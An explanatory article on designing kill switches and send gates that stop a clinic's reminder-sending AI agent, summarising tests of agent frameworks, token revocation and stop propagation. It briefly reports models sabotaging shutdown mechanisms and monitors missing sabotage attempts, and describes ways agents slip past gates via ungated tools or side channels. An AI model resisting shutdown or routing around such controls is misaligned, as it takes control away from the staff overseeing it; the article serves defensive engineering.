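Once a new setting reaches the gate, it applies to the next message. The clinic's queue releases one message every two seconds, so if the setting takes five seconds to arrive, two or three more wrong reminders go out.

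If each message is labelled with who produced it, a gate can hold the agent's messages and let through those that staff write themselves, along with the approved notice that a person will answer soon. Without labels, the gate has to hold every message or none.

Munirathinam built a comparable check for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. When an ordinary automated account tried to start a new program, the check either allowed it with a warning or refused it, depending on the setting. The check did not affect an administrator's account, which was on a list of exceptions. This single demonstration showed that the mechanism works but did not measure its reliability. Two of its limits also matter for a clinic.

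The check covers attempts to change something or open a connection, but not reading, so an agent behind it can still look things up. A send gate doesn't cover reading either, so it wouldn't help if the agent's fault were opening the wrong patients' records.

The other limit is that Munirathinam's check lets every action through when it breaks down, so that a fault can't paralyse the servers. A clinic should do the opposite and hold messages whenever the gate cannot read the switch, since a late reminder does little harm. A broken gate then blocks the agent's messages even when nothing is wrong with the agent, so somebody has to receive an alert.

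A gate blocks only the actions that pass through it. If the agent can also send e-mail or change bookings, each of these needs its own check. The check for bookings has to sit in front of the calendar, because those changes never pass through the message queue. The most likely failure is probably that someone forgets to add one of these checks. Before relying on a gate, the clinic should list every tool that lets the agent change anything outside its own program and try each one with the switch set to stop.

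The gate also leaves the agent running, so the agent keeps reading patients' messages and writing replies, which the gate holds. After an hour, staff would have to sort through replies to questions they had already answered themselves. This is the main reason to stop the loop as well.

### The agent's credentials

Revoking the agent's access works even if the agent program is faulty or someone has taken it over, because the calendar, patient records and messaging system then reject the agent's requests. It also stops the agent from reading records, which a send gate does not do.

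How quickly closing an agent's account stops the agent depends on tokens. The agent program proves its identity to an authorization server, receives a token that is valid for a limited time, and presents it with every request to another system. Many systems check only that the token is genuine and has not expired, because contacting the authorization server each time would slow down every request. These systems therefore accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has closed the agent's account in the meantime.

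Okta, a company whose software manages logins for people and AI agents, describes this limit in its own kill switch. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but the tokens it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator explicitly revokes them.

Suppose the agent sends all the clinic's reminders using its own token, which was issued at 09:00 and is valid for one hour. If the administrator blocked new tokens at 09:12, the existing one would still work until 10:00. The queue would be empty at 09:40, so the block would not stop any of the wrong instructions from reaching patients. With tokens that last five minutes, at most 150 more reminders would go out after the block. Revoking the token can be faster still, but only if the system that receives it checks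 for revoked tokens. The clinic should ask its vendors whether their systems do this.

The sending program probably has its own account with the phone provider, in which case the administrator also has to revoke that account's credentials. Staff who send texts through the same program then can't send them either. Disabling an authorization server can similarly cut off other software that gets its tokens from that server. A sudden loss of access can also interrupt a booking change halfway through.

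Someone also has to activate Okta's switch by hand, because strange behaviour and policy breaches don't trigger it. If administrators need to respond quickly, Okta advises them to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for disabling the agent manually. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but no current release has them.

The NCSC's advice, as Turner reports it, reduces the token problem in two ways. It recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests that a proxy, a program through which the agent's requests pass, could add the credentials to each request, so that the agent never holds them. Such a proxy would be a natural place for a send gate. When somebody presses the switch, the proxy stops adding credentials, and the agent has no token to use.

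### The network and the message provider

The bluntest option is to cut the connection. The NCSC's advice, published on 20 August according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. Turner writes that, in the NCSC's view, this may require ending the agent's process and also having controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the connection between the agent and the model.

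If the clinic interrupts the connection to the model, the agent program gets no new replies, so all 40 conversations stop, but queued reminders still go out. If the clinic blocks the sending program's network access, the reminders stop within seconds, but so does everything else that uses the same connection, possibly including staff messages, the notice to waiting patients, and incoming mail.

To prepare for cutting off an agent's network access, the NCSC recommends denying access by default and permitting only the connections the agent needs. If the agent runs on a separate machine with, for example, three permitted connections (to the model, the calendar and the queue), the clinic can close those three without changing the rest of its network.

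None of this helps if the agent and its queue run on a vendor's servers, as they will at many clinics. Unplugging the clinic's router would only prevent the staff from seeing what the agent was doing. The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which highly autonomous agents run, so a clinic that rents its agent should treat it mostly as a list of questions for the vendor. The NCSC intends to replace this provisional advice with formal guidance.

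The phone provider is a better place to stop the reminders if the clinic has its own account there. Suspending the account, or revoking the key the sending program uses to log in, stops them wherever the agent runs. It also stops every other text from the clinic. If the clinic can do this on the provider's website, it takes a minute or two, during which another 30 to 60 reminders go out. If it has to call a support line and wait 20 minutes, 600 more reminders go out.

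When a connection is cut, the sending program records only that a delivery attempt failed, so its messages aren't properly held. Depending on its settings, it may discard a message after a few attempts, or keep trying and send the whole backlog as soon as the connection returns. Staff should therefore pause the queue before anyone restores the connection.

### Commercial kill switches and the question of which agent

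Products with similar names act at different points in this chain. ServiceNow's disables the trigger that starts a run. This prevents new runs, but the run that produced the clinic's reminders had finished long before 09:12. Okta's acts on credentials. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on an organisation's computers, where an administrator can use it to end a program or isolate the machine from the network. With it, Yue would not have had to hurry to the Mac mini, but it is no use to a clinic whose agent runs on a vendor's machines.

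A buyer should therefore ask exactly what the product blocks after someone presses the button, and what happens to work the agent has already handed on, because the product's name doesn't make either clear.

Another, more basic objection to these products is that a stop button doesn't help anyone work out which agent to stop. The clinic in the example has only one agent, but suppose it adds a second for billing and a third for test results, each from a different vendor. If all three send texts from the same phone number through the same account and a patient complains about a strange text, staff can't tell from the message which agent sent it. Munirathinam describes a similar problem on servers, where an agent that uses a person's credentials looks the same as that person.

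Trzupek and the NCSC both advise giving each agent a separate identity. This helps if the system records the identity with each outgoing message, because staff can then look up which agent sent the text. The lookup still takes time, and it doesn't reveal the source of the fault if another agent caused it, for instance when the billing agent enters a wrong date that the reminder agent passes on to patients. With the clinic-wide switch, staff can stop all the agents before they know which one is at fault, and keep them stopped until they find out. That is usually acceptable for a clinic, but it would disrupt a hospital with fifty agents far more, so the hospital has a stronger reason to label everything its agents do.

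### A combination for the clinic

In the table, the clinic has its own account with the phone provider, and the sending program and the agent use separate credentials. The last column shows how many wrong reminders go out after staff press the switch at 09:12.

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | How soon | What it misses | What else it disrupts | Further wrong reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
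| Instruction to the model | Work that the model abandons in response | When the model next reads, if at all | The queue, and any model that carries on | Almost nothing | 840 |
| Agent program's loop | New requests to the model and new tool calls | At the next check, usually within seconds | The queue and other programs outside the loop | Replies in the 40 conversations | 840 |
| Send gate | Every outgoing action at that exit | With the next message | Exits without a gate, and reading of records | Little, but held messages accumulate | About 3 |
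| Agent's credentials | Reading and acting under the agent's identity | At once if systems check for revoked tokens, otherwise when the tokens expire | Programs with their own credentials | Unfinished booking changes, and other software on the same authorization server | 840 |
| Phone provider's account | All texts from the clinic | One or two minutes online, longer by phone | Bookings, e-mail and web chat | Staff texts and text notices to patients | 30 to 60 |

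The clinic's switch should simultaneously close the send gate at each exit, to hold back the 840 reminders, and stop the agent's loop, so that it writes no more. Both work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, and staff can still send their own messages. Also telling the model to stop would add no protection the clinic could rely on.

Suspending the provider's account and revoking the agent's credentials are the backups if the switch fails. Whoever presses the switch should watch the count of sent messages for a minute. If it is still rising, the person on duty suspends the provider's account first, to stop the texts, and then revokes the credentials in case the agent is also changing bookings. If the fault is that the agent is reading records it shouldn't, the person on duty revokes the credentials first. Tokens that last five minutes make revoking credentials a much more useful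 backup, and they add no daily work for the clinic because the agent program renews them automatically.

Relying on the second line alone would be a mistake, because the logins it requires usually belong to an administrator. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, who says that someone has to be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". A receptionist can do that with a button that closes the gates, but not if she first has to find the one person who knows how to disable an authorization server.

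A clinic that rents its agent may be unable to install a gate, and the vendor may offer only a way to turn the agent off. Before signing, the clinic should find out whether turning the agent off also holds the queued reminders. If it doesn't, the clinic can stop them only by suspending its account with the provider. The login for that account should be kept with the duty phone, and staff will have to call patients until the account is active again.

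## Stopping actions that are already under way

The send gate can hold the 840 reminders because none is being sent yet. The 40 conversations are harder to stop because at 09:12 the agent may be halfway through moving one patient's booking while an e-mail to another patient is connecting to the mail server. In-flight actions like these have started but have not reached their commit point when someone presses the stop. What happens to them depends on how the agent program pauses, cancels and times out its work. Developers usually take those functions from a framework, a ready-made kit for building agents.

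Khan, who found none of six such frameworks fully reliable, set out what people expect of these functions as four conditions:

1. While a task waits for a person's decision, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a task resumes after a pause, each of its actions takes effect at most once.
4. Once the program has reported a task as cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that task takes effect.

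A controlled action, such as sending a text, is one that the organisation has made subject to a stop or an approval. Looking up a free slot is not a controlled action. An action "takes effect" when it passes the commit point, so a tool may go on computing after a stop as long as the action doesn't pass that point.

None of the six frameworks guarantees these conditions in writing. Khan derives them from the functions' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that everything pauses. Khan calls the result a mismatch with expectations and leaves open whether any particular case is a bug. A programmer might read the documentation more narrowly, but a receptionist who clicks "reject" will assume that the action won't happen.

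The basic tests used no language model. Each was the smallest program that could show one kind of failure. Its "action" was to write an entry in a log, so Khan could see whether the action came before or after the stop. He decided what would count as a failure before running each test, and he got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

### Another action goes through during an approval pause

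Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she can't come on Thursday. The model replies with two tool calls at once, one to cancel the appointment and one to text her that it is cancelled. The clinic requires a receptionist's approval for cancellations, because some tests are urgent.

1. The agent program starts both calls in the same step.
2. The cancellation reaches the approval pause and waits.
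3. The text doesn't depend on the cancellation, so it goes out.
4. The receptionist sees that the test is urgent and clicks "reject".
5. The appointment stands, but the patient has a text telling her that it doesn't.

The pause suspends only its own branch of the work. Khan calls this a sibling leak, and it occurred in all five frameworks that let a person approve an action beforehand. The receptionist couldn't have prevented it by responding faster, because she receives the request for her decision only after the whole step has ended, and by then the text has been sent.

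To find out when actions take effect during an approval pause, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with three to eight parts, one approval point and one to three actions. All 577 actions on a parallel path in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same path. A developer can therefore prevent the problem by placing the action after the approval. This only works if the developer decides the order, but often the model decides it by putting both calls into one reply.

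### A cancelled task still sends its message

A receptionist notices that the agent is e-mailing directions to the wrong patient and cancels the task. The screen shows "cancelled", but the e-mail still goes out two seconds later.

An e-mail can still go out after the agent is cancelled because the agent program has given the slow job of sending it to a worker thread, a strand of the program that runs alongside the main one. Cancelling stops the main strand from waiting for a result, but the worker thread keeps running and sends the e-mail. Khan observed this in all five frameworks written in Python. Tools that regularly hand control back to the main strand stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where he tried them (LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK), but even those tools carried on in LangGraph's JavaScript version. The receptionist can't tell which kind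 of tool she has cancelled.

Zhan and colleagues compared the documentation of several widely used standards and found that stopping work under way depends mostly on whether the software doing it acts on the request, unless someone kills the whole process. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, a cancellation is an attempt whose "success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

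### A timeout appears before the action takes effect

The agent program gives its booking tool ten seconds to move an appointment from Tuesday to Friday. The tool spends eleven seconds searching for a free slot and makes the change at second twelve. Meanwhile, the program has reported a timeout, which means only that it has stopped waiting for the tool. The receptionist has booked the patient into another slot by hand, so the patient now has two appointments.

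Khan found that the frameworks handle this differently. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the action took effect after the timeout. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit on any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting until the tool finishes and then reports a timeout, although the action has already happened.

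The problem is worse when the request has already left for another company's system. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine models office tasks in a set of simulated services for mail, billing, support tickets and the like, and made some requests time out. Sometimes the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models then repeated it in just 0.5% of cases, because they looked before trying again. In other cases the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. The same models looked, found nothing and often sent it again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of cases. (Li planted these faults, so the figures don't indicate how often such faults occur in practice.)

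Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this. After a timeout, an agent that finds no trace of its action can't tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. If it was lost, the agent has to send it again at some point to finish the job, for example after ten minutes. If the original is slow and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent has seen exactly the same things by the ten-minute mark, so it also sends again, and the action happens twice. Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of cases, and the average task took 50 minutes.

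An idempotency key helps prevent duplicate actions. It is a label that stays the same each time the program attempts the same action, so the receiving service can carry out the first request with that label and ignore any others. When Li let every simulated service accept such keys, the share of cases with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second, so ordinary software, not the model, should attach the key. The agent's own report does not reliably reveal duplicates, since agents reported success in 90% of the cases with duplicates.

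### A resumed task sends twice

One step in the clinic's workflow texts the patient "We have received your request" and then asks a receptionist to approve the change. She approves it ten minutes later, and the patient receives the same text again.

LangGraph saves its position only at the start of a step, so after a pause it restarts the step from the beginning. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in its documentation that any code before the pause will run again. Khan reproduced this repetition in both versions of LangGraph. The other three frameworks he tested for this problem keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

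In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer on LangChain's forum describes the obvious workaround of splitting the step in two, so that the first part sends the text and the second asks for approval. The developer also found an internal marker that shows whether a step is resuming, but automatic retries also set it, so it isn't a reliable way to distinguish a resume from a retry. Splitting the step solves the problem for ordinary pauses, but not for a crash just after the program sends the text and before it records having done so. Khan reported a fault of this kind to LangGraph's developers. After the same crash, one machine repeated the action and another didn't.

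An idempotency key covers both cases if it stays the same between attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period in which it falls. This method looks risky for text messages, because the key changes if the model words the reminder slightly differently on the second attempt. A retry that falls just inside the next period also gets a new key.

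Khan prefers to name an action by its purpose, for example "refund for order 512". The clinic could use "first reminder for appointment 4711". After the fasting mistake, the corrected reminder would need its own name, or the system would reject it as a duplicate.

### Six frameworks and Temporal

Temporal is software that runs long business processes and recovers them after a crash. Developers often recommend it for problems like these, and Khan ran the same tests on it. In the table, "yes" means the failure occurred.

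| Software | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after a cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Acts first, then reports the timeout |
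| Temporal | Yes | No | Yes, unless the tool sends heartbeats | Yes |

The cancellation column refers to tools running on a worker thread, except for LangGraph.js, which has no such distinction. For Python LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, Khan had to set the time limit from outside the framework, because the versions he tested have no built-in limit for a whole run.

Temporal records the result of every completed action and reads it back after a restart, so it doesn't repeat a text. The other failures can still happen, although Temporal doesn't claim that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that a tool receives a cancellation only if it sends heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is still working. By default, Temporal may also retry a tool that times out, even if the first attempt is still running. In the Temporal forum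 post *startToCloseTimeout not terminating execution of activity*, Shawn_Jones describes a scheduled job that ran to the end after its timeout while the next scheduled run started beside it. The reply confirmed that this happens unless the job sends heartbeats and checks for cancellation.

### How often real models cause the leak

An action can leak through during an approval pause only if the model requests several actions at once. Khan gave four models three tasks known to provoke this and ran each task 100 times per model, for a total of 1,200 runs. An action went through during the pause in 215 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. When Khan routed the same actions through his own gate, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

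The consequential action ran before approval every time a model made its calls together, but the test's design almost guaranteed this. Khan's workflow put the approval and the action on separate branches, and the random workflows had already shown that LangGraph lets the action run in that arrangement. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often models make their calls together in tasks chosen for the purpose. A program that places the approval directly before the consequential action would have held the action until it was approved.

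Khan also wrote the tasks himself. To see whether models combine a consequential action with a harmless lookup elsewhere, he tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations by other researchers. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into one reply in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did. This second pattern matters more for the clinic, because cancelling an appointment and texting the patient are both consequential. Khan wrote five more tasks of that sort, such as publishing software and notifying colleagues, and GPT-4o made both calls together in all 500 runs, though it is an old model.

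The paper is a preprint, and one person designed the tests, wrote the tasks and built the gate that passes them. LangChain's documentation independently confirms the repeated step, and Khan found public complaints from users about repeated and cancelled work, but none from anyone whose agent had acted while they were still deciding. A clinic should therefore treat duplicates and late messages as faults it will probably meet, and an action that leaks through during an approval as a rarer fault that is worth preventing because a rejection can't undo it.

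### Three possible designs

Khan argues that software that runs actions in parallel can handle an approval pause in only three ways. He assumes that actions in the same step can take effect independently. He also assumes that a pause suspends only its own branch and can't be answered until the step returns control.

In the example of the cancellation and the text, if nothing makes the text wait for the receptionist's decision, it can go out during the pause, which is the leak. If the step's own schedule makes the text wait, it must do the same for every other consequential action in the step, and those actions no longer run in parallel. The only other possibility is a component outside that schedule, such as a send gate, which checks each action against the state of the decision before letting it through.

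Khan presents this as a map of the possible designs, not a formal proof of impossibility. The component doesn't have to be a separate product. A framework's developers could build one in, provided the scheduler can't bypass it.

Running actions one at a time would suit many clinics. If three actions take a second each, the patient waits three seconds instead of one for a text message reply. Similarly, the agent supplied with τ-bench keeps only the first tool call in each reply and drops the rest. But running actions one at a time only deals with approvals. The late e-mail, the late booking and the repeated text each involve a single action, so they can happen even when nothing runs in parallel, and the clinic still needs the gate for them.

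### What the gate does with each action

The rules below follow Khan's gate, with the clinic-wide switch added. A "task" is one piece of the agent's work, such as handling one patient's request. The gate identifies an action by its task and its idempotency key.

```
When a program submits an action:
    task is on the cancelled list      -> refuse
    action is on the released list     -> refuse as a duplicate
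    action is on the rejected list     -> refuse
    action is on the held list         -> keep holding
    switch is set to stop              -> hold
    action needs approval              -> hold
    otherwise                          -> add to released list, let through

When staff decide on a held action:
    task is on the cancelled list      -> refuse
    staff reject the action            -> move to rejected list
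    switch is set to stop              -> note the approval, keep holding
    otherwise                          -> move to released list, let through

When staff cancel a task:
    add the task to the cancelled list
    keep its held actions, unsent
```

When the worker thread submits the e-mail with the directions, the gate blocks it because the task is on the cancelled list. The gate also blocks the late booking, provided that the agent program cancels a task whenever it reports a timeout. When LangGraph repeats a step, the gate rejects the second text as a duplicate because it has the same key as the first. The gate holds individual actions, not the whole conversation, so it holds the text about Thursday's appointment only if the clinic has marked such texts as needing approval.

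An early version of Khan's gate lacked the line about actions already on the held list, which can look redundant. If a program resubmitted a held action without the approval requirement, the gate let it through but left the old entry on the held list, so a later approval would have released the action again. Random testing exposed this fault. Khan later found another by checking every small case in a mathematical model of the gate's logic.

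Two of the clinic's rules differ from Khan's design because its switch has to be reversible. The clinic's gate keeps the held actions of a cancelled task for the record, whereas Khan's drops them. Khan's design also has no organisation-wide switch. Because the clinic has one, its gate must check the switch again when someone approves an action. Otherwise, a receptionist who approves a message at 09:13 would send it despite the stop.

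The gate adds an action to the released list before letting it through. If the program crashes between these steps, the list will include a message that was never sent, and the patient will get no text. If the gate sent the message before listing it, a crash might lead to the patient getting two. For a reminder, a missing text may well be worse than a duplicate, so after a crash staff should compare the last few entries with the phone provider's records.

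Khan's tests suggest that a gate interferes little with normal work. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it let all 20 legitimate changes through and added about a thousandth of a second to each. Connecting a tool to the gate took 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs connecting is more work.

### One route around the gate

All of Khan's results for the gate depend on every action with an outside effect requiring permission first. If a developer later adds an e-mail tool that skips the gate, the tool will keep sending e-mails after 09:12 while the screen shows "stopped".

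Routes like this can open without anyone adding a tool. In one of Khan's experiments, Llama 3.3 invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs. Some agent programs pass any unknown name to a general-purpose tool that tries to carry out the request. Unless that tool also submits its actions to the gate, the agent can use it to bypass the gate.

The more reliable protection is to block all network connections from the agent's tools except the one to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, so the developer notices the mistake in normal use rather than during an emergency. Khan's repaired versions of all five Python frameworks worked under such a block.

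An agent blocked from the network can still act through other programs. If it may write to a shared folder, and another program e-mails everyone on a list in that folder each night, the agent can cause e-mails to be sent without opening a connection. Khan prevents this by also restricting which files a tool may write. A clinic that can't set up such restrictions should at least find out which other programs act on files or records the agent can change.

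### The message admitted just before the stop

Even when every action goes through the gate, there is a delay between the check and the handover to the phone provider, and a careless design makes it longer. If the sending program checks the switch once and then sends a batch of 100 reminders, it can keep sending for more than three minutes after a stop. It should check the switch before each message, after looking up the number and preparing the text.

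Zhan and colleagues narrow the gap further with a lock, which only one part of a program can hold at a time. Their system makes its final check of each action while holding the same lock that a stop command needs, so the check and the stop can't overlap. If the stop gets the lock first, the system refuses the action. If the action gets it first, the system accepts the action, logs it and passes it on. The system separately counts actions accepted before the stop is fully in force, but doesn't reverse them.

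A clinic's developers then have to decide how long the sending program holds the lock. If it holds the lock until the provider confirms receipt, no handover can begin or continue after the screen shows "stopped", but if the provider takes 30 seconds to answer, the stop also takes 30 seconds. If the program releases the lock straight after the check, the stop works at once, but one message may still be leaving. The second option seems better for a clinic, with a display such as "Stopped. One message is still being handed over."

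The clinic's queue releases a message every two seconds. If each handover takes a fifth of a second, a stop has a one-in-ten chance of arriving during a handover, and at most one reminder goes out after the stop. With ten sending programs working in parallel, up to ten could go out.

The display should also show a stop as complete only after every gate has confirmed it. In the main tests by Zhan and colleagues, confirming a stop command to the busiest machine could take about 2.3 seconds. When they overloaded the system with 63 agents, reports reached the central controller too late for it to confirm containment in any of 22 runs, and faulty actions continued in 21 of them. The controller never reported success, though, and staff who see "not yet confirmed" know to turn to the backup and suspend the account with the phone provider.

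If the gate lets a reminder through a tenth of a second before the receptionist presses the switch, the reminder goes to the patient. A faster gate makes this less likely but can't recall the message, and Khan says his gate can't control actions already released. The clinic has to add that patient to the 360 who already have the wrong instruction.

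## Building and testing the clinic-wide switch

For its switch, the clinic needs a setting that the gate checks before letting a message through. At 09:12 the receptionist changes that setting from "run" to "stop". Some of the 840 waiting reminders may still go out if the change is slow to reach the gate, or if messages can bypass the gate by a route nobody thought of.

### One setting with a version number

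The clinic should keep the setting in a database, where it survives a restart. If the sending program kept it only in its own memory, a crash at 09:20 would erase the stop. The program would restart with its default value, and if that was "run", it would send the remaining reminders. For the same reason, a gate that has just started should hold everything until it has read the setting.

The setting needs two fields, a value of "run" or "stop" and a version number that rises by one with every change. Suppose the setting is at version 7, "run", and the receptionist changes it to "stop", which creates version 8. If the network then delivers a delayed copy of version 7, the gate compares the version numbers and ignores the older copy. Without version numbers, the gate would accept the old "run" and start sending again.

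Version numbers also help after the stop. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that holds the credentials for cloud servers so that agents don't have to. Each approved action carries the version number that applied when it was approved, and the prototype rejects the action if the number has risen since. At the clinic, all 1,200 reminders would carry the number 7. When the agent restarts under version 9, the gate can still identify the 840 held reminders as being from before the stop and keep them until a person decides what to do with them.

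Pressing the button should be the only step. The system can ask for the reason once the stop is in force.

The agent's credentials should allow it to read the setting but not to change it. Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, cites tests of thirteen models by Palisade Research, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even with explicit instructions not to interfere. (Kelly's company sells a kill switch, but Palisade's results appeared in a research journal. The models differed widely.)

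Sending the stop through an agent is also slow. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) describes a system that manages a zone of shared radio frequencies and must act when one user interferes with another. When an AI agent handled the interference, the median time from detection to a verified fix was about 74 seconds over ten trials. A fixed rule that applied a prepared response took 0.14 milliseconds to decide, in a system that takes a measurement every tenth of a second. Radio equipment is very different from a reminder service, but a 74-second delay at the clinic would mean another 37 wrong reminders.

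The button should also work without the vendor's support desk, because staff there may not answer at 09:12. A clinic should not plan around a switch it has only seen in a demonstration. A ServiceNow community post said that the AI kill switch shown at the company's conference in May would not be available for another month or two, and suggested other ways to stop agents until then.

### Getting the stop to the gate

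The propagation delay is the time between pressing the stop and the last part of the system acting on it. If the gate reads the database before every message, the delay is a few thousandths of a second. The clinic's queue would need 30 reads a minute, which a database can easily handle, so a single clinic has no reason to do anything more complicated. Services that send far more messages, or have gates in several places, usually give each gate its own copy of the setting. The copy can be out of date, and there are two ways to update it.

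With polling, the gate requests the current setting at regular intervals. The most messages that can leave after the stop is

rate × (polling interval + handover time), rounded up.

The clinic sends one reminder every two seconds, and handing it to the phone provider takes a fifth of a second. If the gate polls every five seconds, at most 3 more reminders go out after the receptionist presses the button (0.5 per second × 5.2 seconds = 2.6). The average is a little over one, because the receptionist will usually press the button partway through a polling interval.

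It matters much more that the system checks the switch when it sends each message. Some systems check only when the agent writes the message. Such a system would have checked the reminders at 09:00, when the switch was still set to "run", so all 840 would go out over the next 28 minutes, even after the screen showed "stopped".

With pushing, the database sends the new setting to the gate as soon as someone changes it. This cuts the delay to a fraction of a second, but a gate that misses the notice may never receive the stop. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this failure by building a system with eight gateways, which check an agent's actions much as the clinic's gate does, and two relay servers, each passing notices to four gateways. They blocked the connection between one relay and its gateways before withdrawing the agent's permission. The relay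 received the notice, stored it and confirmed receipt, but its gateways never got it. Of the 225 actions that followed, 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 after the researchers set up the whole system again on other machines.

The figure of 112 is the number of actions assigned to the four gateways that were cut off, so it doesn't measure how often notices go missing in practice. The experiment shows that a confirmation of receipt does not prove that the agent has stopped. In a further test with a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, the agent attempted 31 more calls after a normal stop, and the gateways refused them all. When the notice didn't get through, the agent made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases.

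Polling can make up for a lost push, but only if the gate requests the current setting. Liu and colleagues found that their sender treated a notice as delivered once the relay had confirmed it, and no longer returned it when the relay polled. A gate that polls only for new notices may therefore receive none while the setting is "stop".

Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 gateways with part of the normal delivery path suppressed. At 20% suppression, pushing combined with an independent repair path let through fewer than one outdated action per gateway, compared with about 50 for polling a log. At 50% suppression, the combination still let through fewer than two per gateway, but it exceeded the researchers' limit on messages between machines.

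For this clinic, pushing would prevent about one reminder per incident, which isn't worth the extra software. It may be worth it for faster senders. Belsky, in *Your AI Agent Is Running Wild and You Can't Stop It*, imagines an agent that sends marketing e-mails in batches of 100 every two seconds. Polling every five seconds could let out three more batches, or 300 e-mails.

### What a faster switch is worth

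With a gate that polls every five seconds, up to 363 patients receive the wrong fasting instruction. Almost all of those messages leave before the switch has anything to do with it:

| Period | Length | Wrong reminders sent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed the mistake | 10 minutes | 300 |
| Staff have noticed but not yet pressed the switch | 2 minutes | 60 |
| The stop is on its way to the gate | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 3 |

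Noticing the mistake at 09:05 instead of 09:10 would have prevented 150 reminders, while a switch with no delay would have prevented 3. Once the switch's delay is down to a few seconds, a clinic should focus on noticing mistakes sooner.

One inexpensive way to limit the harm from a wrong reminder is to send only the first 30 in each batch, copy in a member of staff, and hold the rest until that person has read the message and released the others. If the reader spots the mistake, 30 patients get a wrong instruction instead of 363. The reader must know the fasting rules, because the wrong sentence looks normal to anyone else.

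Automatic monitoring can help, but it misses a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials, and it caught only 8 of the 40 every time. Those attacks were sabotage attempts designed to be hard to find, whereas the clinic's mistake is in plain sight in 1,200 messages. The figures therefore can't be applied to the clinic, but they are still a reason to keep a person reading the messages.

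The speed of the switch matters again when the delay runs to minutes, as it did at Google on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full incident report. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added code to the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its quota. The code came with a "red button" to turn it off. Engineers introduced the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during this rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, such a change arrived with some fields left blank. It spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program in every region.

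Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. The stop therefore took half an hour to complete after the diagnosis, whereas the clinic's queue would have been empty after 28 minutes.

Recovery took longer still. In one large region, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. In a shorter report the next day, Google (2025) put the whole outage at three hours.

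Google's 15-minute rollout had to reach a worldwide network, so it is a poor guide to how long the clinic's switch will take to reach two or three gates. The 15 minutes of preparation are more relevant, because Google already had a button and engineers still had to get it ready after they knew they needed it. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that the team had relied on the button as its safety plan and perhaps expected it to work faster. He concludes that kill switches are necessary but can't replace introducing a change gradually, which at the clinic means starting with the first 30 reminders.

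The outage also took down the page where Google reports outages to customers, and the first public notice appeared about an hour late. A clinic can make the same mistake by putting the stop button on the server that runs the agent. If the agent overloads that server, the button stops responding too.

### When the gate can't read the setting

Sooner or later the gate will try to read the setting and get no response. It can then hold all the agent's messages ("fail closed"), let them through ("fail open"), or use the last value it received.

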